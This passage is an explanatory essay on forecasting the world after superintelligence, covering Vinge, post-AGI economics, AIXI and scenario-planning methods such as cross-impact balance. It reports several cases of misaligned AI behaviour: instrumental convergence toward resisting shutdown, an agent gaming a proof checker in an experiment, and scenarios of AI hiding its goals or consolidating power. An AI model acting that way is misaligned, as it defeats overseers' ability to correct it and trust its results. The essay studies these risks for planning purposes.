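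More evidence about medium-range skill should arrive in 2030, when the next group of tournament questions can be scored. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, planners will have to make their most important decisions before they see those results.

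## What can be said about the world after superintelligence?

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that people cannot predict what follows the creation of minds more intelligent than their own. He thought science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first. They had once set their strangest stories millions of years ahead, but their careful extrapolations now led to something unknowable quite soon. Vinge described this as an "opaque wall across the future".

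Vinge's reasoning runs as follows:

1. Technology will soon create greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.
2. Progress will then become much faster, partly because the new minds will create still more intelligent ones.
3. The change will be as great as the one from animals to people. Natural selection solves problems slowly, by trial and error in the real world, while people can try things out in their heads. The new minds will do this far faster again.
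4. People will therefore have to discard their existing models.

Steps 1 and 2 may be right, though researchers disagree about how long growth can feed on itself. But step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. An amateur playing chess against the strongest program can't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play just as well. The amateur can still predict that the program will win, and that its bishops will stay on squares of one colour, because that is a rule of the game, which greater intelligence can't change.

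Genewein and colleagues list some limits that would apply even to a superintelligence. It could not send signals faster than light, or solve problems that mathematicians have proved no program can solve. It could not play provably perfect chess, because that would require examining far more positions than any computer could. But these limits rule out less than they seem to. A program can beat everyone at chess without playing perfectly, and nobody can tell from such a list whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

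Predicting the result of a chess game also depends on knowing that the program's goal is to win. Nobody knows what goals a future superintelligence will have. Genewein and colleagues discuss a partial substitute for that knowledge, called instrumental convergence. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more energy and computers, and less easily if it is switched off, so systems with very different goals would have reason to acquire resources and resist shutdown. Researchers have theoretical designs that would remove the tendency to resist shutdown, but have not yet turned them into guarantees for the most capable models.

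Vinge's barrier is more convincing for minds that differ in kind from ours than for human-like minds that run very fast. Vinge called the fast minds "weakly superhuman" and the different ones "strongly superhuman". He doubted that a dog's mind, however fast it ran, would ever arrive at a human insight. Economists already have tools for studying a world with a great many fast, human-like workers, but they have much less to offer on strongly superhuman minds.

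Vinge himself made predictions about the world after superintelligence. He expected the new minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, and he expected bans on AI to fail because any country that ignored them would gain an advantage. He seems to have believed that some forces, competition above all, would still operate.

### What is possible, what is stable and what will happen

Claims about the world after superintelligence can be about what is possible, what would be stable, or what will happen, and writers often shift between them. For example, it is possible for every country to give up its nuclear weapons, but this may not be stable, since a country that secretly kept a few would become very powerful. Whether it will happen depends on politics. The table shows how far four bodies of knowledge support each kind of claim.

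| Source of knowledge | What is possible | What is stable | What will happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical law | Strong support | Very little | Only that nothing will break the limits |
| Economics | Some, by showing which outcomes fit together | Fair support, given the assumptions | Only if the assumptions hold |
| Competition and selection | Little | Strongest here | Only if rivalry continues |
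| Theory of intelligence | Upper limits on any mind | Little | Little |

### What known physics permits

The engineer Eric Drexler developed a method he calls exploratory engineering, which involves designing something that nobody can build yet in order to check whether known physical law permits it. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), Drexler explains that the aim is to find a lower bound on what future technology can do. If a cautious design would work, a cleverer one should do at least as well.

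Drexler's model case is spaceflight. Around 1900 nobody could build a large rocket, but the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky could calculate how one would perform:

Δv = v × ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the speed the rocket gains, v is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass at launch and m₁ is its mass once the propellant is gone. Hydrogen burned with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. The rocket must therefore weigh about 8.5 times as much at launch as it does empty, so about 88 percent of its launch mass has to be propellant, which is awkward but physically possible.

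No one in 1900 could have used the calculation to predict that the Soviet Union would reach orbit first, in 1957, or that people would walk on the Moon and then not return for decades.

Drexler later applied the method to nanotechnology, in which machines would build products atom by atom. One result, from Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing and Technology Policy*, is that aircraft and spacecraft structures could weigh about a fiftieth of those in use at the time, judging by the known strength of diamond and graphite. A superintelligence could make spacecraft structures at least that much lighter if it could manufacture the parts, but Open Philanthropy found little consensus on whether manufacturing with atomic precision is feasible at all.

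Robin Hanson, who admires the method, writes in *My Critique Of Drexler* that it gives little idea of how fast progress will be. Drexler's conclusions would fit steady progress for a few more centuries, or much slower progress for millennia. Hanson guessed that the world had made 10 to 30 percent of the progress needed for full nanotechnology in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, and that the rest would take one to three centuries. A reader replied that this was reasonable if human minds did the work, but not if machine intelligence did much of it. We can't determine from physics how much faster the machines would be.

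Drexler has also made a bolder claim, about what will happen and not only what is possible. Edge's *Drexler's Law* records it as "Physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law". There are exceptions, such as Concorde, which carried passengers at twice the speed of sound until 2003. No airline replaced it when it retired, mainly because of the cost.

### What economics predicts about wages and output

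Hanson's book *The Age of Em* starts from one technology, the scanned human brain or "em", and works out the consequences using ordinary supply and demand. Suppose legal work pays $50 an hour and the computer that runs an em lawyer costs $2 an hour. Whoever controls a good em lawyer can profit by running another copy, and competitors will keep adding copies until the wage falls to about $2 an hour, just enough to keep an em running. People who own shares or land grow rich, while people who depend on wages cannot compete with ems.

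This inference depends only on cheap copying and open competition, so it applies to AI workers too. Much of the book's other detail assumes workers with human minds, habits and loyalties. Hanson expected brain scanning to arrive before other kinds of human-level AI, which now looks unlikely. He also thought the age of em might last only a year or two of calendar time before something stranger replaced it, so the book does not describe an end state.

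In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek reaches a similar conclusion by asking what is scarce in each period:

| Period | Output | What is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Before industry | Y = A·F(T, L) | Land |
| Industrial age | Y = A·F(K, L) | Labour |
| After AGI | Y = A·F(K, L + M) | Neither labour nor machines, in particular |

Y is output, A is technology, T is land, L is labour, K is capital, and M is AI systems and robots. Before industrialisation, population grew until wages fell to subsistence. Industrialisation then made labour the scarce factor, and average pay in advanced countries rose about 20-fold. In the last row, Korinek adds labour and machines together because he assumes that either can do any job. Companies can keep building machines, so human labour stops being scarce.

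*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates how wages might change as AI automates more work. It ranks tasks by the computing power needed to automate them and has AI take over harder tasks each year. Wages depend on whether automation pushes workers into fewer tasks faster than investment in new capital makes the workers who are still needed more valuable.

| Scenario | What AI automates | Wages |
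|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A steady share of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some hard ones remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

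Output grows by about 2 percent a year under business as usual and eventually by 18 percent in the two AGI scenarios. The second figure is easy to check:

(A − ρ − δ)/η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2 = 0.18

In this formula, A is the yearly output from each unit of capital, δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, ρ measures people's impatience, and η measures how much they dislike consuming less now to have more later. With the same numbers, the wage starts at about 1.4 in the model's units and ends at 0.5. Workers would lose almost two-thirds of their pay while the economy doubled roughly every four years.

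The result is only as reliable as the numbers used. If A were 0.3, growth would be 8 percent. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, Korinek and Suh find that growth eventually stops and wages do even worse. If AI also automates invention, wages and all other returns rise.

A small change in what machines can do matters even more. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), one essential physical task that machines can never perform is enough to protect workers' share of income. If that kind of work has a weight of 20 percent in production, workers receive 20 percent of output however large the economy becomes. The constant share comes partly from the formula the paper uses, but automating 99 percent of tasks can still have the opposite effect on pay from automating all of them.

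Korinek suggests that people might keep some work, such as leading religious services, playing professional football and providing therapy. He expects many of these niches to shrink as AI improves and people get used to it. He also rejects the argument that people will always find good work because everyone has a comparative advantage in something. He notes that horses still have a comparative advantage, but the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value.

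We can't tell from current wage data which scenario is under way. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would still raise average wages in the United States, even as labour's share of national income falls. Wages also rise at first in the baseline AGI scenario, so a government that waited for them to fall would get very little warning.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys growth models and concludes that the path of output after AGI is "radically assumption-sensitive". A more modest prediction about prices is more reliable. Korinek points out that if computers and robots become cheap relative to land and energy, land and energy become expensive relative to them. This is a reason to doubt the view of some people in Silicon Valley that everything will become nearly free. Someone who owns neither land nor energy and can sell only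 labour could struggle to pay rent even in a very rich world.

Korinek's newest scenarios model modest, substantial and extreme change, but only for 2026 to 2030 (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*).

### What competition would reward

Economic models usually assume that someone enforces contracts and protects property. Participants at a July 2025 workshop on what might follow AGI considered whether such arrangements would survive. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether anyone could compete with "locusts", groups that use every resource to multiply as fast as possible.

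A simple calculation shows why this is a worry. Suppose one society spends a third of its output on its members' welfare, reinvests the rest and grows by 12 percent a year, while a rival reinvests everything and grows by 18 percent. Even if the rival begins with only 1 percent of their combined wealth, it will have half after about 88 years and 99 percent after about 176. This can happen without either society attacking the other, because spending on welfare slows growth.

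How much generosity slows growth depends on its cost. In a very rich economy, a comfortable life for everyone might take only 1 percent of output. The generous society's growth would then fall from 18 percent to 17.8 percent, and a rival starting with 1 percent of the wealth would need about 3,000 years to catch up. Physical limits would end such growth long before then. The generous society could also stop the rival, or insist on an agreement, while the rival was still small. Selection is therefore a good reason to doubt that expensive generosity would last in open competition, but this reasoning applies much less to cheap generosity or to a world where someone can enforce rules.

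Researchers at the workshop disagreed about states in much the same way. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, argued, in joint work with Allan Dafoe, that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI replied with a model in which two rival states can reach an equilibrium that preserves welfare. Both can be right because the outcome depends on how many rivals there are and what each can do to the others.

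The workshop did not produce a convincing route to a good outcome. One organiser concluded afterwards that the best available plan was still, in effect, to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights held. AI 2040, published about a year later, is far more detailed, but its epilogue relies on much the same two things.

#### Losing influence without losing a war

States and companies have looked after people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) considers what happens as AI fills those roles. A company replaces staff because its competitors have done so. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI firms has less reason to listen to voters. Each decision may look sensible on its own, but together they erode people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. The paper argues that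 this could happen without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a hostile system.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the economic part to four steps: AI becomes capable, organisations adopt it widely, people lose their jobs, and eventually they cannot afford to live. The last step is the weakest, because people without jobs can live on state payments or income from property, as many pensioners do.

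It is harder to say whether a state would keep paying people it didn't need. Oil-rich countries offer some evidence, because a government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens' taxes. Many such governments are autocratic. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it remained a democracy. This suggests that institutions built early can outlast the need for people's labour, at least for decades and in a country whose allies are also democracies.

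The gradual story also assumes that people don't interrupt the technology that is taking away their influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. But people who were losing their jobs might well interrupt it if they could still vote and strike. Gradual disempowerment is therefore best read as a claim about a tendency, which a society could resist if it noticed it early.

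### Limits on any possible mind

The theory of universal AI starts from the best conceivable agent and works down. It measures intelligence with the Legg–Hutter score, which adds up an agent's performance across every task a computer could in principle pose:

score = sum over all tasks of 2^(−K) × V

V is how well the agent does on a task. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks count for more. The theoretical agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It considers every computable explanation of what it has seen, favours the simpler ones, updates its beliefs as evidence arrives and plans accordingly.

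Even AIXI has to learn about the world by observing it. Suppose two explanations fit everything it has observed, and their shortest programs are 10 and 12 bits long. AIXI gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the simpler one, and further thought will not change them. If it then runs an experiment whose result is 16 times more likely under the longer explanation, the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of that explanation. A superintelligence would also need new evidence to choose between two theories that fitted the existing data equally well. For example, if it couldn't simulate the body accurately, it would have to test a treatment for ageing on living things and wait for them to age.

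The theory has large gaps. No computer can run AIXI, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has derived practical methods from it that work at scale. AIXI also does best on average over all possible tasks, but may not do best on the ones that matter in our world. The most serious gap for picturing a future society is that the original theory places the agent outside its environment, so it can't represent a world containing several agents like itself. Researchers have recently extended the theory to cover that case, but it still doesn't specify what goals such agents would have.

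### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues also start from current AI. By their standard, a superintelligence must outperform human experts who have only 2010 technology, because experts with newer technology could win by building a superintelligence first. It must also be broadly capable, which rules out AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. It does not have to be a single mind and could consist of millions of copies.

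The copies would have advantages that people lack. They could read several books in seconds, pass on what they had learned directly, and start or stop whenever there was work to do. All of these advantages grow with computing power. The report describes four ways in which AI might get from AGI to superintelligence, and they could happen together:

| Route | How it would work | What could slow it |
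|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers train larger models on more data with more chips | Cost, chips and energy; too little good training data; a ceiling on current methods; no good tests of general ability beyond the human level |
| Paradigm shifts | Researchers find new designs or ways of learning | Good ideas get harder to find; some may prove themselves only after expensive large-scale trials |
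| Collectives | Many AGI systems divide up work, as companies and markets do | Each extra agent needs chips and energy; large groups are hard to coordinate |
| Recursive improvement | AI helps to build better AI | Experiments take time and computing power; returns may diminish; AI trained on its own output can get worse |

Recursive improvement can take three forms. AI can write better code and design better chips. It can produce knowledge and training data that later systems learn from. Groups of agents can specialise, then use the resources they save to grow and specialise further. Genewein and colleagues compare these to genetic evolution, cultural evolution and the division of labour, and note that AI can change its own "genes" far more quickly than people can change theirs.

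A shortage of training data may matter less than it once seemed, because AI systems can generate data by solving problems and acting in simulations. Ideas getting harder to find may also be a minor obstacle, because a company could increase its number of AI researchers 18-fold within weeks, or even hours. That would make up for a fall in productivity as large as the one in chip research, though the researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

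Two other obstacles look more serious. The first is the "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that AI trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a modern system trained only on knowledge from before Newton would reach general relativity. They count proving a new theorem as exploration within concepts that people supplied, so AI's recent mathematical results don't settle the matter. Even if the barrier is real, it might limit only individual systems, and large groups of them could still become superintelligent.

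The evaluation problem is that developers find it harder to tell whether a system has improved once it is more capable than the people judging it. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some other agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott. If a process rewards such tricks, scores can keep rising after real progress has stopped.

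Governments could also slow all four routes deliberately, perhaps after an accident. Military and economic rivalry would push the other way.

#### One transformation or several?

Genewein and colleagues describe a series of transformations instead of a single step. This depends on AI progress continuing, and perhaps accelerating, after AGI, and they do not give a probability that it will.

AI could plausibly transform fields at different times, because progress in mathematics depends mainly on thinking, whereas medicine needs trials and energy needs power stations. Society might therefore absorb one upheaval while the next was still developing. Even if the best models stopped improving, Genewein and colleagues expect the price of existing abilities to keep falling until automated mental work became an ordinary commodity. They call this "cognitive industrialization", and it is one of their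 firmer expectations because it requires no further AI breakthrough.

They think AI is unlikely to stall at exactly the human level, since several of the obstacles would have to prove insurmountable at once. With low confidence, they expect AI either to level off before AGI or to pass fairly smoothly into a weak form of superintelligence, but they do not rule out a much faster intelligence explosion. All of this assumes a good enough solution to the problem of keeping AI safe and aligned with human aims, which they stress is far from certain.

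If superintelligence first comes from large groups of roughly human-level systems, it will be closer to what Vinge called weakly superhuman. Models of wages, trade and rivalry would then remain useful for some time after it arrived, and the point beyond which Vinge thought the future could not be predicted would come later than he expected. A new kind of mind, produced by a paradigm shift or by rapid self-improvement, could make that point come much sooner.

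## How are sets of scenarios built when no one can give probabilities?

Theories of growth, competition and intelligence are consistent with many futures and give no probabilities for them. Planners in other fields have faced the same problem, and they usually write a set of scenarios and test a plan against each one.

### From nuclear war to oil prices

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND in the 1950s, studied how a nuclear war might start and what would follow. Nobody could estimate the odds from past cases, because no two nuclear powers had ever fought such a war. Kahn wrote out imaginary sequences of events and called them "scenarios", a term he borrowed from the film industry. They helped officials find points where a different decision would have changed the outcome.

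Pierre Wack adapted the method for the oil company Shell around 1970. His team's first scenarios mostly combined obvious uncertainties, and he later judged them of little use because managers learned from them only that the future was uncertain. The team then looked more closely at who controlled the oil. Demand was rising fast, and some exporting countries had little reason to pump more, since they couldn't usefully spend the extra income. A squeeze on supply looked hard to avoid, though nobody could say when it would come. Wack presented scenarios based on this reasoning to Shell's directors in 1972. War in the Middle East and an oil embargo followed in October 1973, and the price roughly quadrupled within months.

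Writers on management often credit the scenarios with helping Shell cope better than its rivals. They may be right, but the evidence is one company's experience of one crisis, and companies whose scenarios missed the crisis had no reason to publicise them.

### From a question to a set of stories

Practitioners differ on the details, but a typical exercise has seven steps. Suppose a health service is thinking of buying AI systems:

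1. Choose a question that somebody actually has to decide. Here it is whether to sign a ten-year contract with a single AI company.
2. List the driving forces, meaning anything that could change the answer. These might include the pace of AI progress, the number of competing suppliers, the law on medical liability and the age of the population.
3. Pick out the critical uncertainties, which matter a great deal and could go either way. The population will almost certainly get older, so ageing goes into every scenario. The pace of progress and the number of suppliers could go either way.
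4. Combine the possible outcomes into candidate futures.
5. Discard the combinations that contradict themselves.
6. Write a narrative for each remaining future that explains how events could lead there from today.
7. Test the decision in every scenario and change it where it fails. If many companies end up selling equally good systems, the long contract wastes money. If one company dominates and rations access, the contract could be very valuable. A shorter contract with a right to renew at a fixed price might be tolerable in both cases.

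None of these steps requires a numerical probability, but people still judge likelihood when they treat ageing as near certain or discard a combination because it seems implausible.

### Three ways to combine uncertainties

The simplest tool for step 4 is a two-by-two grid. The planner takes the two most important uncertainties, chooses two extreme outcomes for each, and writes a scenario for each of the four combinations. The health service's scenarios would range from slow progress with one supplier to fast progress with many. Four scenarios are few enough for people to remember and debate in an afternoon.

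In an example of a larger grid, Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI risk, combines three possible speeds of progress towards AGI with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, which gives nine scenarios. Considering both together matters because the best speed can depend on the difficulty. Someone might want AGI to come late if safety is hard, but sooner if it is easy.

A grid leaves out anything that doesn't follow from its two axes. For example, none of the health service's four boxes includes a future in which patients refuse to let AI treat them.

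Morphological analysis can handle many more uncertainties. The analyst lists the possible values of each one, forms every combination, and removes those with incompatible values. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) began with 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions. One is whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. Another is whether at least twenty countries or regions, including the United States, China and the European Union, have a binding agreement that restricts AI development.

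Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. Ruling out one combination of answers to two of the questions removes a quarter of these, or 128. CFG did this when it judged that an escalating state-backed race between the United States and China was unrealistic unless AI could already automate research. That judgement is open to doubt. The United States began building an atomic bomb before anyone had shown that one would work, partly for fear that Germany would build one first. Governments might also race for AI because they expect it to automate research, before it can do so.

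There are soon too many combinations of uncertainties to examine one by one. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 uncertainties and 47 possible values in total, which produce 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts about each uncertainty and used software to reduce the answers to four scenarios. People turn to this method because they don't trust forecasts but, as Convergence Analysis points out, the result has predictive value only to the extent that the experts' forecasts do.

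Cross-impact balance replaces the choice between "possible" and "impossible" with a score. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* credits the method to Weimer-Jehle, who published it in 2006. *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, from ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart centre that developed the method, recommends this kind of method for subjects that people understand only qualitatively and that are too complicated to work out in their heads.

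### A small cross-impact case

The example below has three uncertainties, which the method calls descriptors, and each has two possible states:

- AI progress is fast or gradual.
- Control of the best AI is concentrated or dispersed.
- International coordination is strong or weak.

Each score runs from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). All the scores here are invented.

| If this is true | Push towards fast progress | Push towards concentrated control | Push towards strong coordination |
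|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is fast | | +2 | −3 |
| Progress is gradual | | −2 | +2 |
| Control is concentrated | +1 | | +2 |
| Control is dispersed | −1 | | −1 |
| Coordination is strong | −2 | +1 | |
| Coordination is weak | +2 | −1 | |

The scores are based on simple assumptions. Fast progress lets the leader pull away from its rivals and leaves little time to negotiate. Concentrated control means fewer parties have to agree. Strong coordination slows development and limits who may build the largest systems. To keep the table small, any influence that favours one state counts equally against its alternative, so if "fast" scores +3, "gradual" scores −3.

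The score of any state is the sum of the pushes it receives from the other descriptors:

score(state) = sum over the other descriptors of C(their current state → this state)

Here C is the number in the table. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) gives the standard rule for keeping a combination, which is that every state in it must score at least as high as its alternatives.

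One possible combination is fast progress, concentrated control and weak coordination. "Fast" receives +1 from concentrated control and +2 from weak coordination, for a total of +3. "Concentrated" receives +2 and −1, for a total of +1. "Strong" receives −3 and +2, for a total of −1, so its opposite, "weak", scores +1. Each of the three states scores higher than its alternative, so the combination stays.

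| Combination | Score for fast | Score for concentrated | Score for strong | States that lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, concentrated, strong | −1 | +3 | −1 | Fast, strong |
| Fast, concentrated, weak | +3 | +1 | −1 | None |
| Fast, dispersed, strong | −3 | +3 | −4 | All three |
| Fast, dispersed, weak | +1 | +1 | −4 | Dispersed |
| Gradual, concentrated, strong | −1 | −1 | +4 | Concentrated |
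| Gradual, concentrated, weak | +3 | −3 | +4 | All three |
| Gradual, dispersed, strong | −3 | −1 | +1 | None |
| Gradual, dispersed, weak | +1 | −3 | +1 | Gradual, weak |

Two of the eight combinations survive, but changing one of the twelve judgements by two points can replace one of them. Suppose that countries agree to move the most advanced work into one joint project, so strong coordination pushes harder towards concentrated control. If the score for that effect rises from +1 to +2, the combination of gradual progress, concentrated control and strong coordination also survives, on a tie. If it rises to +3, that combination stays and the one with dispersed control drops out.

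A cautious planner would also keep the rejected combination of fast progress, dispersed control and weak coordination. It fails on only one state, and it describes a situation many people fear, in which several rivals race without any agreement.

Real applications are much bigger. Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) uses 11 descriptors with a total of 45 states to explore the world in 2040. A zero in its table can mean that one state hardly affects another, that the effects cancel out, or that the team was too unsure to judge. All three count as zero in the sums, even though in the third case the effect is unknown.

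Ross and Ross described Germany's energy transition with 15 descriptors of three states each, which requires 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 scores. They had a single AI model play a panel of five experts who argued about each score, and they kept more than 250,000 words of transcripts so others could check the reasoning. Simulating the panel makes the method far cheaper, but five characters played by one model may share its blind spots. Ross and Ross also gave each score a confidence level and reran the analysis many times with randomly altered scores, a sensible guard against the fragility in the small example.

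The scores are only as good as the opinions behind them, and the arithmetic can't improve them. But explicit scores let a critic point to the −3 for fast progress and coordination and explain why it should be −1. With an intuitive story, the same disagreement might never come up. *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, which applies cross-impact balance to a widely used set of climate scenarios, warns that weak consistency checks may also artificially narrow the range of futures that people consider.

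### Three sets that look to about 2030

The British government, the OECD and CFG have each published a set of AI scenarios for policymakers. The OECD's set appears in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains a shorter version. None of the three sets includes probabilities.

| Set | Who took part | Uncertainties chosen | Left out |
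|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, June 2026 | 13 government bodies in workshops; outside advisers and reviewers, including staff of Google DeepMind and IBM | Capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses, global cooperation | Any new action by the UK government |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Nine specialists in computer science or robotics in interviews; an OECD expert group as reviewers | How far AI's abilities advance | Detailed social and economic effects |
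| CFG | 20 experts from academia, civil society and government | Nine yes-or-no questions, summarised as speed of progress and centralisation | People with direct industry ties; some plausible combinations |

The British set has the most elaborate history. For the first version, Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, the office consulted more than 70 experts and also commissioned research on how the public saw the scenarios. Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. Checking the outcomes against one another cut these to 13, and the experts voted for the final five. In 2026 the office made job losses a separate, sixth uncertainty and scored each scenario from 1 to 5:

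| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Take-Off is the only scenario in which AI outperforms experts at virtually everything, and it also has the worst scores for security and cooperation. A department that tests its policies on this set will therefore never test them against a world in which such AI exists and does what its owners want. That world would also have serious problems, starting with the question of who owns the AI. The nearest equivalent in the 2023 set scored 4 on safety, although it also covered AI with the wrong goals.

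The Government Office for Science left new British policies out of its scenarios because a scenario that already included a successful government intervention could not be used to test whether one was needed. The omission also makes the scenarios look worse than anyone needs to expect.

CFG made a more questionable cut when it dropped futures in which powerful open models, which anyone can download and modify, circulate without large-scale misuse. It did this to keep the number of scenarios manageable and because it thought misuse more relevant to policy, not because it considered these futures unlikely. That is reasonable for someone planning cyber defences, but a minister deciding whether to restrict open models would see too little of what they might give up by doing so.

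CFG's outside experts widened the set of scenarios in one respect. The draft assumed that an AI arms race would lead to open conflict, but some reviewers thought a long, tense standoff was just as possible, so the published version includes both endings. Each of its five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff) has two endings.

Hobbs and colleagues describe four broad classes of scenario for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* pairs these, in order, with four historical cases: passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster after about 1960; antibiotics, whose discovery slowed after the 1960s; Moore's law; and DNA sequencing, which improved at an accelerating rate. The classes share some of the weakness of Wack's first attempts, because they mostly vary one obvious uncertainty, but they offer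 a common baseline to which others can add politics and economics.

The stall scenario as written is already out of date, because it has AI's abilities largely unchanged after 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the length of software task that the best systems could complete half the time at just over two hours. By February 2026, that length had reached 12 hours, according to the Government Office for Science. Progress could still level off later. The office's scenarios don't cover an immediate plateau, because the office assumes substantially more capable AI than existed in mid-2026 even in the slowest one.

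#### Can a planner really do without probabilities?

The health department's use of the British set shows that choosing among scenarios can still depend on how likely they are. The department kept three of the five scenarios, all with advanced AI, because it wanted to study what the health system would do with highly capable AI. It interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check the results. But the exercise did not test the department's strategy against a slowdown, and leaving out the slow scenarios is reasonable only if they are unlikely or would be easy to handle.

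Convergence Analysis points out that an ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but most work in some and fail in others, so the planner eventually has to ask the narrower question of which group of scenarios is likelier. Suppose a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent a £20 million loss in only one scenario. On cost alone, it is worth buying if that scenario has more than a 5 percent chance of happening. People who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree that it is above 5 percent.

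### What breaks beyond superintelligence

All three sets assume that the forces their makers chose will still be the important ones at the end of each scenario. That is reasonable for a 2030 in which AI has progressed slowly, but much harder to defend once AI is far more capable than people.

Hobbs and colleagues rate AI on nine abilities from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning roughly human level. They include superintelligence as a speculative variant of their fastest class and rate it "above 5" on seven of the nine. That rating would apply equally to a system slightly better than people and to one that outperforms tens of thousands of experts.

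Some uncertainties would also lose their meaning. Job losses are a useful axis while most adults work for pay. If hardly anyone does, the important question is who receives the income from machines, and on what terms.

The decision-makers may also change. One of CFG's nine questions is whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. This assumes there are still two countries and two developers making their own decisions. The British scenarios each end with a few paragraphs on the years to 2040. Those for Take-Off discuss whether the United States will restrict access to its best systems, and also warn that the systems might take extreme measures to gain power. If the systems succeeded, the American government might no longer decide who had access.

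The scenario sets allow for AI as an actor. In Take-Off, the leading system hides its goals and controls critical infrastructure, and in one of CFG's endings, AI systems try to consolidate power in 2031 and 2032. But these stories stop at about the point where such systems would start to shape events.

Another problem with cross-impact balance is that it assumes the influences stay the same. In the invented example, fast progress scored −3 for coordination because diplomats would run out of time. Superintelligent systems might draft and verify a treaty within hours, which could turn the −3 into +3. With that change, every combination with fast progress fails, and only gradual progress with dispersed control and strong coordination survives. This is useless to a planner who wants to know what happens after fast progress. Ross and Ross acknowledge that their random shocks don't solve this.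 The method looks for combinations that hold steady, and it would need fundamental changes to represent a break in the system.

A planner could build one set of scenarios that runs until superintelligence arrives, and a second set that starts from several different ways it could arrive. The second set would use new uncertainties, such as how many superintelligent systems exist, who can give them orders, whether anyone can withdraw those orders, and whether states still control the use of force. Physical limits could be treated as true in every scenario, as the ageing population is in scenarios for the health service. The list of new uncertainties would still be a guess by people who have never seen such a world, so splitting the scenarios makes the ignorance easier to work with but doesn't remove it.

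### Do scenario exercises improve decisions?

There is much less experimental evidence than the method's popularity would suggest, and it shows effects on judgement more clearly than effects on results.

Scenarios can make people less overconfident. In experiments published in 1993 by Paul Schoemaker, a decision-making researcher, business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. This is probably an improvement, because people's ranges are usually too narrow, but wider ranges don't necessarily lead to better choices.

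Working through scenarios can also distort people's probability estimates. Philip Tetlock asked experts to think through different futures for countries such as Canada, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The more ways the experts imagined something could happen, the more likely they thought it was, but they didn't lower their estimates for the alternatives. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes therefore added up to well over 100 percent. Open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters, were especially prone to this. Anyone who asks for probabilities after a scenario workshop should check that those for mutually exclusive outcomes don't total more than 100 percent.

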